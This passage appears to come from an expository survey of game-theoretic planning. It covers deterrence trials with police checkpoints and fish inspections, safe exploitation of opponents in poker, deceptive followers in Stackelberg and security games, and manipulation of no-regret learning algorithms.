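To explain these results, Banerjee and colleagues model each driver's choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. In their model, a potential drunk driver takes one of three roads or stays home each night. If he meets a checkpoint, he learns that a crackdown is under way and raises his estimate of the risk on that road. He learns nothing on nights he stays home, so he can only guess whether the crackdown has ended.

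The researchers estimated what drivers believed at the start by fitting this model to the arrests and accidents. Drivers expected a crackdown to last only a few days. While it lasted, they expected a checkpoint on 14.5% of nights on the best road for catching drunk drivers, 11.9% on the second-best and 6.2% on the third-best. A single trip could overturn their beliefs about the best and third-best roads, but their belief about the second-best carried as much weight as about eight nights of experience.

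This may explain a surprising result from the end of the trial, when the police held one last checkpoint at each station's second-best place. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did, although this estimate is imprecise. They might have been expected to catch more, because they had never checked there and drivers could have switched to that road to avoid the best one. According to the model, drivers who met a checkpoint on the first road assumed that the second was risky too and stayed away. They were more willing to try the third road, where they expected fewer checks and could quickly find out whether they were right. A predictable plan can therefore deter people beyond the places it covers, as long as they overestimate its reach and don't check whether they are right.

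Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to work out how the police should spend 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days.

| What drivers know | Best length of crackdown | Share of checkpoints on the best road | Predicted fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they believed at the start of the trial | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| The same, but the police announce the start | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
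| How long crackdowns last and how often police check each road, but not the start date | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

In the first two cases, the police have to persuade drivers over several months that no road is safe. In the third, drivers already know this, so the police only need to show that a crackdown has begun, and the quickest way is to concentrate on the road that most drunk drivers use. They still put two of the 20 checkpoints on the other roads, because otherwise drivers who knew the strategy would switch to those roads immediately. As in the theory of patrols, the police can let drivers learn the odds if they keep the draw secret.

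The police have not tested any of these plans, and the predictions depend on some very uncertain estimates. For example, the standard error for how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint is almost as large as the estimate itself. The model reproduces the main patterns in the trial, but the researchers fitted it to the same data.

### When holding back pays

When police in Rajasthan rotated their checkpoints, night accidents fell by about 30% with one checkpoint a week and 46% with three, though the estimates are too noisy to show that three worked better. At fixed sites, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often, and accidents did not clearly fall at any frequency.

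The difference between the two countries may come from what people learned in each encounter. A Chilean vendor could see which coolers the inspectors left closed and use that knowledge at every market. A driver at a rotating checkpoint learned that the police were active, but not where they would be next, and he had no obvious way to beat a breath test. If this explanation is right, a planner should act less often when each use of a plan exposes a weakness that the opponent can exploit again. When the opponent learns only that the planner is active, acting more often may deter him more.

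A predictable plan can still be worth using for a short time. In Chile, the first few visits reduced sales more than later ones, especially on predictable schedules. In Rajasthan, the fixed checkpoints caught the most drunk drivers in the early weeks. A planner could start with the best single option and vary it before the opponent adapts, but neither trial tested this switch.

Neither trial involved AI advice or an organized opponent, and the plans were less regular in practice than on paper. In Rajasthan, the police held only 63% of the scheduled checkpoints that surveyors went to observe, so even a driver who knew the schedule could not have relied on it. Drivers also seem to have learned mostly from their own experience. If news of a checkpoint had spread quickly, accidents should have dropped over the next few nights, but Banerjee and colleagues found no such drop. In Chile some information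 did spread, since about 4% of vendors in control markets within 10 kilometers of an inspected circuit hid or "froze" their hake. An organization that pooled its members' sightings would have much more information than any one vendor or driver, so it would probably adapt faster.

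## Exploiting an opponent's habits while limiting one's own exposure

An opponent may need weeks to notice a pattern, as the Chilean fish vendors did, or may have prepared for it before the planner's first move. A planner who can't tell which kind of opponent it faces can still use a forecast without relying on it completely. In the invented penalty game, where the adviser predicts that the keeper will dive left 60% of the time, the kicker can shoot right more often than in the equilibrium mix, but not always.

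| Share of shots to the left | Scoring rate if the forecast holds | Scoring rate if the keeper anticipates and dives right |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (equilibrium) | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| 0% (best response) | 82.0% | 70.0% |

Shooting left 20% of the time gains 1.3 points if the forecast holds and loses 4.1 if the keeper anticipates it. The ratio of gain to loss is the same as for always shooting right, so the threshold is also the same: either strategy beats the equilibrium mix only if the chance of anticipation is below about 24%. A kicker who knew this chance should therefore either always shoot right or play the equilibrium mix. Shooting left 20% of the time suits a kicker who doesn't know the chance, or who can't risk the larger loss from always shooting right.

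Always playing the equilibrium strategy is safe but can mean forgoing large winnings. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) reports the results of a rock-paper-scissors tournament for computer programs. The program that played the equilibrium strategy, choosing at random, placed 20th out of 25. No program could beat it on average, but most of the others won more from weak programs.

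### The restricted Nash response

In games with more options than the penalty game, a planner can often get a large part of the gain for a small part of the risk. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a way to do this called the restricted Nash response. They imagine a player who has studied a poker program and now faces a new version of it. The player expects the new version to play 75% of hands as the old one did and has no idea about the rest. The procedure is:

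1. Fit a model to the opponent's past play.
2. Choose a probability *p* that the opponent follows the model, here 0.75.
3. Change the game so that, with probability *p*, a hidden chance event forces the opponent to follow the model. Otherwise he plays freely.
4. Solve the changed game for an equilibrium and play the planner's side of it.

With *p* = 0 this gives the ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with *p* = 1 it gives the best response to the model. In the penalty game, the kicker's response switches from one to the other at about *p* = 76%, the complement of the earlier 24% threshold. Below 76%, a free keeper can dive right often enough to cancel the forecast habit, so the kicker plays the equilibrium mix. Above it, the kicker shoots right every time.

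In rock-paper-scissors, a player can usefully compromise between exploiting an opponent's habits and limiting their own exposure. Suppose a model predicts that the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
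| Always paper one time in three, otherwise equilibrium | 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| Restricted Nash response, *p* = 0.9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| Best response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 |

The restricted response gains twice as much as the simple mixture at the same exploitability. It drops scissors, which does worst against this opponent, and keeps rock, which beats the scissors he would play if he expected paper. Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than a restricted Nash response.

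They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They built strategies against seven programs and played each strategy against all seven and against a near-equilibrium program. The results for strategies aimed at A60, a weak program, are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Result against A60 | Worst result | Average over eight programs |
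|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response to A60 lost to every program except A60. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though A60 was weak enough to lose to the near-equilibrium program, which was not designed to exploit it.

Against the opponents they were built for, the seven restricted responses won between 1.6 and 7 times as much as the near-equilibrium program did. Averaged over all eight opponents, they won between 43 and 78, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program. The method therefore helps mainly when the planner's model of the opponent is roughly right. An approximate model can be enough. Two of the programs were closely related, and a restricted response built for one won only 6 less against the other than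 the restricted response built for that other program. For best responses, the gap was 31.

### Trusting the model only where there are data

Using a single *p* treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, show how this fails against Orange, an overly aggressive poker program. As they raised *p*, the responses kept improving against the model of Orange but began to do worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. Records of Orange playing against itself were useless, because Orange avoids some situations and the model assumed that Orange would always call in them.

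Their data-biased response uses a separate probability for each decision point. Where the planner has never seen the opponent act, the probability is zero, so the planner prepares for the worst there. Elsewhere it rises with the number of observations *n*, up to a ceiling that the planner sets. One version uses *n*/(*n* + 1) times the ceiling, which is half the ceiling after one observation and 90% of it after nine. With only 100 observed games, the new responses gained very little but also exposed the planner very little. They could even make some use of the self-play records.

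Ganzfried and Sun (2016) argue that a single estimate of the opponent's strategy will almost certainly be wrong, and that the planner should be Bayesian and keep a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies. The distribution better describes what the planner knows, but it does not limit exposure by itself. As Johanson and Bowling point out, a planner who cares only about the next round should play the best response to the distribution's average. A kicker who thinks the keeper dives left either 50% or 70% of the time, with equal probability, would still shoot right every time, because the average is 60%.

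### Get taught and exploited

Both kinds of response guard against accidental errors in the model, but an opponent can also cause errors deliberately. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) describes an opponent who plays one way for several rounds to trick the planner, then exploits the planner's response. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem".

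A player can sometimes teach an opponent to expect a pattern without losing anything. While the kicker plays the equilibrium mix, the keeper can dive left 60% of the time and do no worse on average. Once the kicker starts to shoot right every time, the keeper can dive right and do 9.1 points better per kick.

A restricted Nash response limits the planner's expected loss on each occasion, but the planner can incur that loss repeatedly. The kicker who shoots left 20% of the time loses 4.1 points on every kick until he notices. A data-biased response has the same limitation, and a patient deceiver can also supply enough observations to raise the response's confidence to its maximum.

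A running budget limits the planner's total expected loss. McCracken and Bowling raise the planner's permitted exploitability when it does well, lower it when it does badly, and add a small allowance each game that shrinks over time. With the allowances they used for rock-paper-scissors (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), a planner can expect to lose at most about 7.5 points over 1,000 games, however cleverly the opponent plays. The average loss per game approaches zero as the match gets longer. When they added this rule to each of the 24 tournament programs that modeled their opponents, 15 improved significantly and none got significantly worse.

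The allowance means that the planner can still lose a little in a finite match. Risking only its winnings would not prevent this. Ganzfried and Sandholm explain why with a game that is worth zero to both sides and lasts 100 rounds. A player who is $50 ahead after 50 rounds decides to risk $1 a round for the rest. If the opponent has played the equilibrium all along, the $50 was luck, and the player's plan loses money on average over all such matches. They concluded in 2011 that nobody could exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the value of the game.

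Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain how Ganzfried and Sandholm overturned this conclusion in 2015. In their method, the planner counts the opponent's mistakes instead of its own winnings. The budget starts at zero. After each round, the planner calculates its mixed strategy's average payoff against the action the opponent took, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the budget. If the planner was playing an equilibrium strategy, the result is positive only when the opponent has made a mistake, which they call a gift. The planner may leave equilibrium only for a strategy whose exploitability is within the budget. If the opponent's private information, such as cards, leaves doubt about how bad the action was, the planner assumes the least bad case.

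In the penalty game, this rule never lets the kicker act on the forecast, because neither dive is a mistake against the equilibrium mix and so the keeper gives no gifts. But suppose the keeper can also stay in the middle, where he concedes a goal 85% of the time whichever side the kicker chooses. Each time he stays there, the kicker's budget grows by 5.9 points. After two such gifts the budget is 11.8, enough to play the best response once, which risks 9.1. If the keeper then dives right, 2.7 points remain and the kicker returns to the equilibrium mix. If he dives left, the budget grows by another 10.9.

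The rule fully solves the problem in the sense that a deceiver can win back only what he has already given away. However, the planner has to ignore habits that don't lower the opponent's expected payoff against equilibrium play, including every possible habit in rock-paper-scissors.

A planner can sometimes exploit an opponent without accepting any extra exposure. If a game has several equilibrium strategies, the planner can choose the one that does best against its model of the opponent. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý illustrate this with noughts and crosses in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025). Perfect play leads to a draw wherever the first player starts, but a particular opponent may make a mistake after a corner opening.

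### Checking the strategy before playing it

All of these methods limit the damage through the way the planner builds or chooses its response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a check on the finished strategy. Their program plays repeated hands against an unknown opponent and works as follows:

1. **Detect.** The program sorts the opponent's decisions into groups, such as facing a raise with a pair, and compares how often he takes each action with the equilibrium frequency. It flags an action only if its whole confidence interval lies more than ten percentage points from that frequency.
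2. **Model.** For each flagged action, it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the interval. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 30% and the interval runs from 45% to 65%, the model uses 45%. Everywhere else it assumes equilibrium play.
3. **Respond.** It computes a restricted response to this model, with *p* between 0 and 0.9.
4. **Check.** It calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against the complete strategy. If this exceeds a limit set in advance, the program discards the strategy and keeps or returns to a lower *p*. Otherwise it plays exactly the strategy it checked.

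The first step needs a confidence sequence, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval recalculated after every hand will eventually exclude the true frequency by chance. A confidence sequence is wide enough that, if the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the chance of ever raising a false flag, over all actions and all hands, is at most 5%.

The fourth step does not use the model, so whatever the opponent has taught the program, its expected loss per hand stays within the limit. This holds even if he knows the strategy and changes his play at the best moment, provided the draw stays secret.

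Li and Huang tested the program mainly in Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They first computed the restricted response from a perfect model of the opponent. Against an opponent who calls far too often, the response with *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, it could gain almost nothing within the limit.

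They then played 800 hands against each of 24 artificial opponents whose habits the program had to discover. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly everywhere. The limit was 0.15 chips per hand. One rival method, an all-or-nothing rule, tests a suspected weakness on a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the weakness.

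| Method | Average gain in the last fifth of hands (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not checked |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |

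The program gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, which lost to three opponents because it kept taking losses on inconclusive trials. But most of this improvement comes from the restricted response, since fixing *p* at 0.5 did nearly as well and happened to stay within the limit. The check matters because a planner can't assume that a fixed value will stay within the limit. In a smaller comparison, fixing *p* at 0.7 exceeded it by 65%.

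The coin toss used the same estimates and gained slightly more, but its exploitability reached 2.04. The same thing happens in the penalty game. If the kicker forecasts that the keeper will dive left 46% of the time, barely above the equilibrium 45%, the best response is already to shoot right every time. That gains 0.1 points and risks 9.1. Using such a response half the time halves the risk, but the remaining risk can still be large.

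Li and Huang also tested the get-taught-and-exploited problem. An opponent first showed the program a strong false habit, then played the best response to whatever the program did. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. Against another opponent, who played the best response from the start, it lost 0.014 chips per hand with the limit and 1.79 without it. In 36,000 hands across three games, they found no loss beyond the calculated exploitability. This result is mainly a test of the software, because the bound follows from the definition of exploitability.

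This guarantee is weaker than the one from counting gifts. A limit of 0.15 chips per hand permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, even if the opponent has not first given those chips away. In exchange, the program can exploit habits that it would have to ignore under the gift rule. A planner could apply both rules and lower the limit whenever the gifts run out.

### When the evidence is slow or hidden

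The program is slow to exploit opponents because it requires strong evidence first. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium 10%, the program needs around 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands supplied only 40 to 155 observations for each group of decisions. Of the twelve opponents who deviated slightly everywhere, the program began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

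The program can also miss large mistakes. In a bigger version of the game, Li and Huang set up three opponents against whom a best response would gain at least 1.3 chips per hand. The program gained nothing in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely. Few planners outside card games will see an opponent make 800 decisions, so in practice a method this careful will often recommend the equilibrium strategy.

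Some evidence about an opponent's habits never appears, however long the planner watches. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, studies poker hands that end in a fold, after which the opponent's cards stay hidden. Suppose the opponent holds a strong or a weak hand equally often and folds half the time when the planner bets. The planner should respond differently depending on whether the opponent folds mostly weak hands or mostly strong ones, but it sees the cards only when the opponent calls. A fold rate estimated from called hands alone is zero for both types, and recording more of them doesn't correct the error.

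The planner can estimate which hands the opponent folded by subtraction. Over 1,000 such bets, the opponent should hold about 500 strong hands and 500 weak ones. If 400 strong and 100 weak hands reach the showdown, he must have folded about 100 strong hands and 400 weak ones. This works only if every call leads to a showdown. The planner therefore has to check and call to the end in some hands where it would normally bet and might make the opponent fold.

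Such probes depart from the planner's normal strategy, so an opponent may be able to exploit them. Guo caps each probe's worst-case expected loss, then calculates how often the planner can reach the situation it wants to observe. A higher cap lets the planner reach that situation more often, with diminishing returns. If the planner can reach it only half as often, it needs about twice as many hands for the same accuracy.

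In a simulation of a million hands against an opponent who folded too often, probing raised the gain that the planner could guarantee against that opponent from 0.485 to 0.692. The limit on losses holds against any opponent, but the estimates assume that the opponent's strategy never changes. An opponent who notices the probes could behave differently during them.

### Games too large to check

The final check in Li and Huang's method goes through the whole game. In Leduc hold'em, which has 288 decision points, this takes about three milliseconds. Full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. Even the best programs play only an approximate equilibrium of it, so the gift rule, which needs an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, also fails there. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the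 planner's own starting strategy. The planner can then aim to exploit the opponent without doing worse than that, although it still has to calculate the worst case, at least in a simplified version of the game.

Programs for large games usually look only a few moves ahead and assume good play afterwards. Milec and colleagues point out that these programs therefore miss any mistakes the opponent makes later. In Battleship, a program that considers only where to place its ships, and assumes the opponent will then shoot perfectly, can't take advantage of bad shooting.

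Another approach is to train a neural network to exploit whomever it meets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records of a learning program playing many different opponents. The network uses the history of the current match to adapt without further training. It is trained to maximize its payoff with no limit on exploitability, so it is vulnerable to the kind of teaching described above. A planner could still run a worst-case check on its recommendations, since the check doesn't depend on how the strategy was found. But the game would have to be small enough, and the planner would need the network's probabilities for every situation, including those that have not come up.

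### Outside two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, so the planner always has a safe default. In other games the two can differ. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If one swerves and the other drives straight, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and expects −0.1. The maximin strategy is to swerve every time. This avoids any crash but guarantees only −1, since an opponent who expects it will drive straight.

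In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the planner chooses a probability *ε* that the opponent acts to hurt the planner as much as possible, even if this also hurts himself, and assumes that he otherwise plays his best response. In Chicken, the planner can keep to the equilibrium mix while *ε* is below 10% but should always swerve when it is higher. If the planner has an opponent model, it can use the model in place of the hostile strategy, which extends the restricted Nash response to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. In such games, computing a safe equilibrium is as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, propose a related method for two players, in which the planner specifies its confidence in the prediction and the risk it is willing to take.

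Before using any of these methods, a planner should calculate its maximin value, because it can sometimes protect itself against the worst case without lowering its expected payoff. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender chooses which of three targets to guard. The equilibrium strategy guards them 31%, 47% and 22% of the time, and the safe equilibrium uses the same mix as long as *ε* is below about 31%. This mix gives the defender an expected payoff of −0.96, but an attacker who only wants to hurt the defender can reduce it to −3.06. The maximin strategy (61%, 1% and 37%) guarantees −0.96 against any attacker.

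## When the opponent misleads the model on purpose

In the get-taught-and-exploited problem, an opponent shows the planner a false habit and profits by dropping it. Gan and colleagues study what they call imitative deception, in which a follower responds to everything the leader tries as if he had different preferences, and keeps doing so even after she has settled on a strategy. She ends up with the best commitment against the preferences he pretends to have, rather than his real ones.

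In the two-by-two commitment game, a leader who knows the follower's payoffs commits to playing up half the time. The follower then plays right, so she gets 2.5 and he gets 0.5. If she doesn't know his payoffs, she has to learn them by committing to different chances of up and watching how he responds. An honest follower would play right whenever the chance of up is 50% or less, but the follower can do better by responding differently.

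| How the follower behaves | Leader's best commitment | Leader's payoff | Follower's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | Up half the time | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Plays right only if down is certain | Always down | 2 | 1 |
| Always plays left | Always up | 1 | 1 |

The leader can't detect either pretense from the follower's behavior, because a follower who really had those preferences would behave the same way. He also doesn't need her to trust him at an exact tie. If he plays right whenever the chance of up is 1% or less, she commits to 1%, and they get 2.01 and 0.99.

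### How much deception can cost the leader

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a deceptive follower can bring about any combination of a leader's strategy and his own response that gives her at least her maximin value, and no other. Roughly, he acts as if he would respond to any other strategy in the way that hurts her most. She can't guarantee more than her maximin value against such a follower, so she accepts any outcome that gives her at least that much.

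In the two-by-two game the leader's maximin value is 1, which she gets by always playing up. Deception never pushes her below that value, so a follower who pretends that he will always play left, leaving her with 1, does her as much harm as any pretense can. He gets 1 from either pretense in the table, so she can't tell from his payoffs whether she will lose 0.5 or 1.5. Methods that limit losses from a wrong model don't help, because they protect only roughly the maximin value, which she gets even when deceived.

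Birmpas and colleagues also prove that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can efficiently compute his best pretense. By giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff, he can choose a pretense that leaves her a single best commitment, so the result doesn't depend on how she breaks ties.

In security games, the attacker's best pretense is to make the game look zero-sum. In the earlier example, the attacker values two targets at 3 and 1, and the defender loses 1 whichever he hits. If she knows his values, she loses 0.25 on average. But if he acts as if both targets were worth 1 to him, the game looks zero-sum, so she divides her time equally between them. Her average loss rises to 0.5, and his true average payoff from striking the first target doubles from 0.75 to 1.5.

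In their paper on learning defenders, Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker always has a best pretense that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but no target all of the time, every best pretense leads to it, and making the game look zero-sum is one such pretense. The defender could have computed this strategy from her own payoffs without watching the attacker, so she gains nothing by trying to learn.

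These results assume that the defender plays the commitment that looks best against the preferences she has learned, and that she would believe that an attacker is zero-sum. The second assumption is often reasonable, since an attacker may well want to do as much damage as possible. Gan and colleagues also ignore what both sides gain and lose while the defender is learning.

### Learning how to deceive

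A follower may not know the leader's payoffs either. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that he can learn what he needs by trying out false preferences and watching how she responds. In the two-by-two game, he could first act as if he always preferred left. The leader commits to up, which tells him that she prefers up to down when he plays left. He could then act as if he would play right only if she were certain to play down. If she commits to down, he learns that she prefers (down, right) to (up, left).

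Chen and colleagues prove that a follower can find his best pretense by trying out false preferences on the leader, and that the number of trials he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The result holds only if the leader responds optimally to each false set of preferences without noticing that they all come from one person. This is most plausible online, where a customer can open many accounts with a company whose software sets a personal price for each. An AI adviser that quickly finds the best response to every new customer clearly shows a deceiver what each pretense would get him.

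### Committing to a policy

The leader is vulnerable because she always plays the best commitment against the preferences she has observed. She can instead commit in advance to a policy that specifies which strategy she will play after each pattern of follower behavior. The follower then chooses which pattern to show, knowing which strategy the leader will play in response.

Suppose the defender believes that the attacker values the two targets either at 3 and 1 or at 1 and 1. She adopts the following policy:

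- If he behaves as if they are worth 3 and 1, she guards the first target very slightly less than 75% of the time and the second 25%.
- If he behaves as if they are worth 1 and 1, she guards the first target 50% of the time and the second 49%, and leaves the guard idle for the remaining 1%.

An attacker who really values the targets equally now strikes the second one. An attacker who only pretends to has to strike it too, which gives him 0.51, less than the 0.75 he gets by behaving honestly. The policy therefore cuts the defender's loss against the attacker who values the targets equally from 0.5 to about 0.25, and raises her loss against the other attacker only from 0.5 to 0.51.

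This works only if the deceiver has to keep pretending. Otherwise, he could wait until the defender had settled on the second strategy and then strike the first target, for a payoff of 1.5. Gan and colleagues exclude this because it would reveal the deception, but an attacker who plans a single decisive strike may not care what the defender learns afterward.

In Gan and colleagues' example with two kinds of poacher, a policy gives the defender an average payoff of 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if the poachers were honest and 0 if she ignored the deception. Adding randomness to the policy can help further. In another example, with three kinds of poacher, she gets at most 1/3 from a policy that specifies a single outcome for each kind, but 2/3 from one that chooses randomly between two outcomes. The extra randomness makes imitation less attractive because the imitator no longer knows which target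 he will have to attack.

When there are many possible kinds of follower, even a reasonable approximation of the best policy is NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method is efficient for all large cases. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few kinds of follower, or if the leader randomizes and considers only policies under which each kind does best by being honest. In security games, policies without this extra randomness can also be computed efficiently.

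Researchers have measured the benefit of policies only in simulations with randomly generated payoffs. Gan and colleagues found that a leader who naively trusted a deceptive follower usually did almost as well as with an honest one. Policies helped more when there were many kinds of follower, or when some kinds had interests much more opposed to the leader's than others did. In their simulated security games, policies also made little difference until the researchers added a zero-sum attacker to the kinds that others could imitate. Naive defenders then did much worse, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. A planner who faces a real enemy therefore can't take much reassurance from average results in random games.

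One reason for the mild averages is that deception can benefit the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 if both defect and −1 if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A follower who convincingly acts as if he likes mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to commit to cooperating, and both then get −1. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives another example, in which the leader's estimation method is biased and the follower's manipulation partly corrects the bias.

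### Steering a learning program

In the cases above, the follower sees the leader's strategy before responding. When both sides choose at the same time, round after round, a learning program may choose the planner's actions. The usual test of such a program is its regret, which is the total that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the total that the program earned. A program is a no-regret learner, or Hannan-consistent, if its average regret per round approaches zero in a long game, whatever the opponent does.

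The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it takes the opponent's moves as given. A far-sighted opponent can choose his early moves to influence what the program does later. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) illustrates this with the following game, simplified here by using 0.1 for a very small payoff. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first, then the planner's.

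| | Planner plays left | Planner plays middle | Planner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play bottom while the planner plays right. But if he commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the planner's best response is middle, and the opponent gets −2. The most he can get from any commitment is 0.

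Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the planner's program always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for the other 500.

| After round | Total for always left | Total for always middle | Total for always right | What the program plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
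| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

For the last 450 rounds, middle is the best response to the opponent's play, but the program keeps playing right because middle did so badly in the first half. The opponent earns 2 in each of these rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game, although his best commitment is worth 0. The program's regret is zero, since it earns 0 in total and no single action would have earned more.

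A program that always plays the action with the best total is not a no-regret learner, because an opponent can exploit it in games such as matching pennies. But many standard no-regret methods behave almost the same way, rarely playing an action whose total has fallen far behind. Deng and colleagues call these methods mean-based. The opponent's plan works against all of them, including multiplicative weights, a popular method that raises the probability of actions that have done well.

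### Why swap regret matters

Swap regret is a stricter test. It groups the rounds by the action the learner played and measures how much more the learner could have earned in each group by switching to another action. In the example, the program earned nothing in the 450 rounds when it played right, while playing middle in those rounds would have earned 450. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret approaches zero.

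Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't earn more than his commitment value per round against a learner with low swap regret. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, the opponent's moves form some mix of his actions. Low swap regret means the learner's action is close to a best response to that mix. The opponent therefore gets about what he would get by openly committing to the mix, which can't exceed his commitment value. This holds for every such group of rounds, so it also holds for the average.

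Low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to keep an opponent from earning substantially more than his commitment value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that any learner without it can be exploited this way in some game. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls such learners manipulable. Known techniques convert a no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one, so a planner who relies on a learning program can ask for a no-swap-regret version.

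The protection caps what the opponent gains from steering, but he can still get his commitment value by playing the same mix every round until the learner settles on a best response. Deng and colleagues prove that this works against any no-regret learner with no redundant actions, meaning actions that the learner could replace without ever doing worse. An opponent who faces several learners at once may get less than his commitment value, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners.

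Ordinary no-regret learning is enough when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It is also enough in zero-sum games, because the opponent's long-run average payoff can't exceed the value of the game. The danger therefore arises in games where the learner has at least three actions and the two sides' interests partly overlap. Many real conflicts meet both conditions.

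Steering well can also be hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come close to the best sequence of moves in every non-zero-sum game, even against a mean-based learner whose rule is fully known. This does little to protect a planner, because the result concerns the hardest cases among large games. An opponent can also profit without finding the best sequence, as in the example above, where he only had to change his action once.

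### Using AI advice against a learner

The planner can also be the far-sighted player. If the opponent is a no-regret learner, the planner wants to find its best commitment but may not know the opponent's payoffs. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much an AI adviser can help. The adviser can supply a prediction of the opponent's payoffs or a simulator that predicts the opponent's next strategy from the history of play. They measure the quality of the advice by how much payoff the planner would lose by using the recommended commitment instead of the best one.

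Against some mean-based learners, a planner without advice needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of its actions. With a sufficiently accurate simulator as advice, the number of rounds grows only polynomially, even counting the simulated ones. But the simulator must itself learn without regret and lead to nearly the right commitment, and a planner often can't tell whether it does.

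In games with two actions on each side, the planner can test the advice. In one of Handina and colleagues' examples, the planner has a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 if the opponent plays left and −10 if he plays right. The opponent plays left as long as the planner plays safe at least two thirds of the time. The planner's best commitment is therefore to play the risky action one third of the time, for an average payoff of 0.33. The adviser puts the threshold for playing safe at 70%.

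To check this to within five percentage points, the planner plays safe 75% of the time for a while and then 65%. The opponent settles on left in the first trial and on right in the second, so the threshold must lie between 65% and 75%. The planner can then play safe 75% of the time and earn 0.25 per round. If the opponent had responded the same way in both trials, the planner would have discarded the advice and used a no-regret method.

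In the second trial, the planner loses 3.5 per round once the opponent has switched to right. The guarantee still holds because the test has a limited length, so its losses average out to little per round over a very long game. The guarantee also requires an opponent who adapts reasonably quickly, since a slow one may not show his best response before the trial ends.

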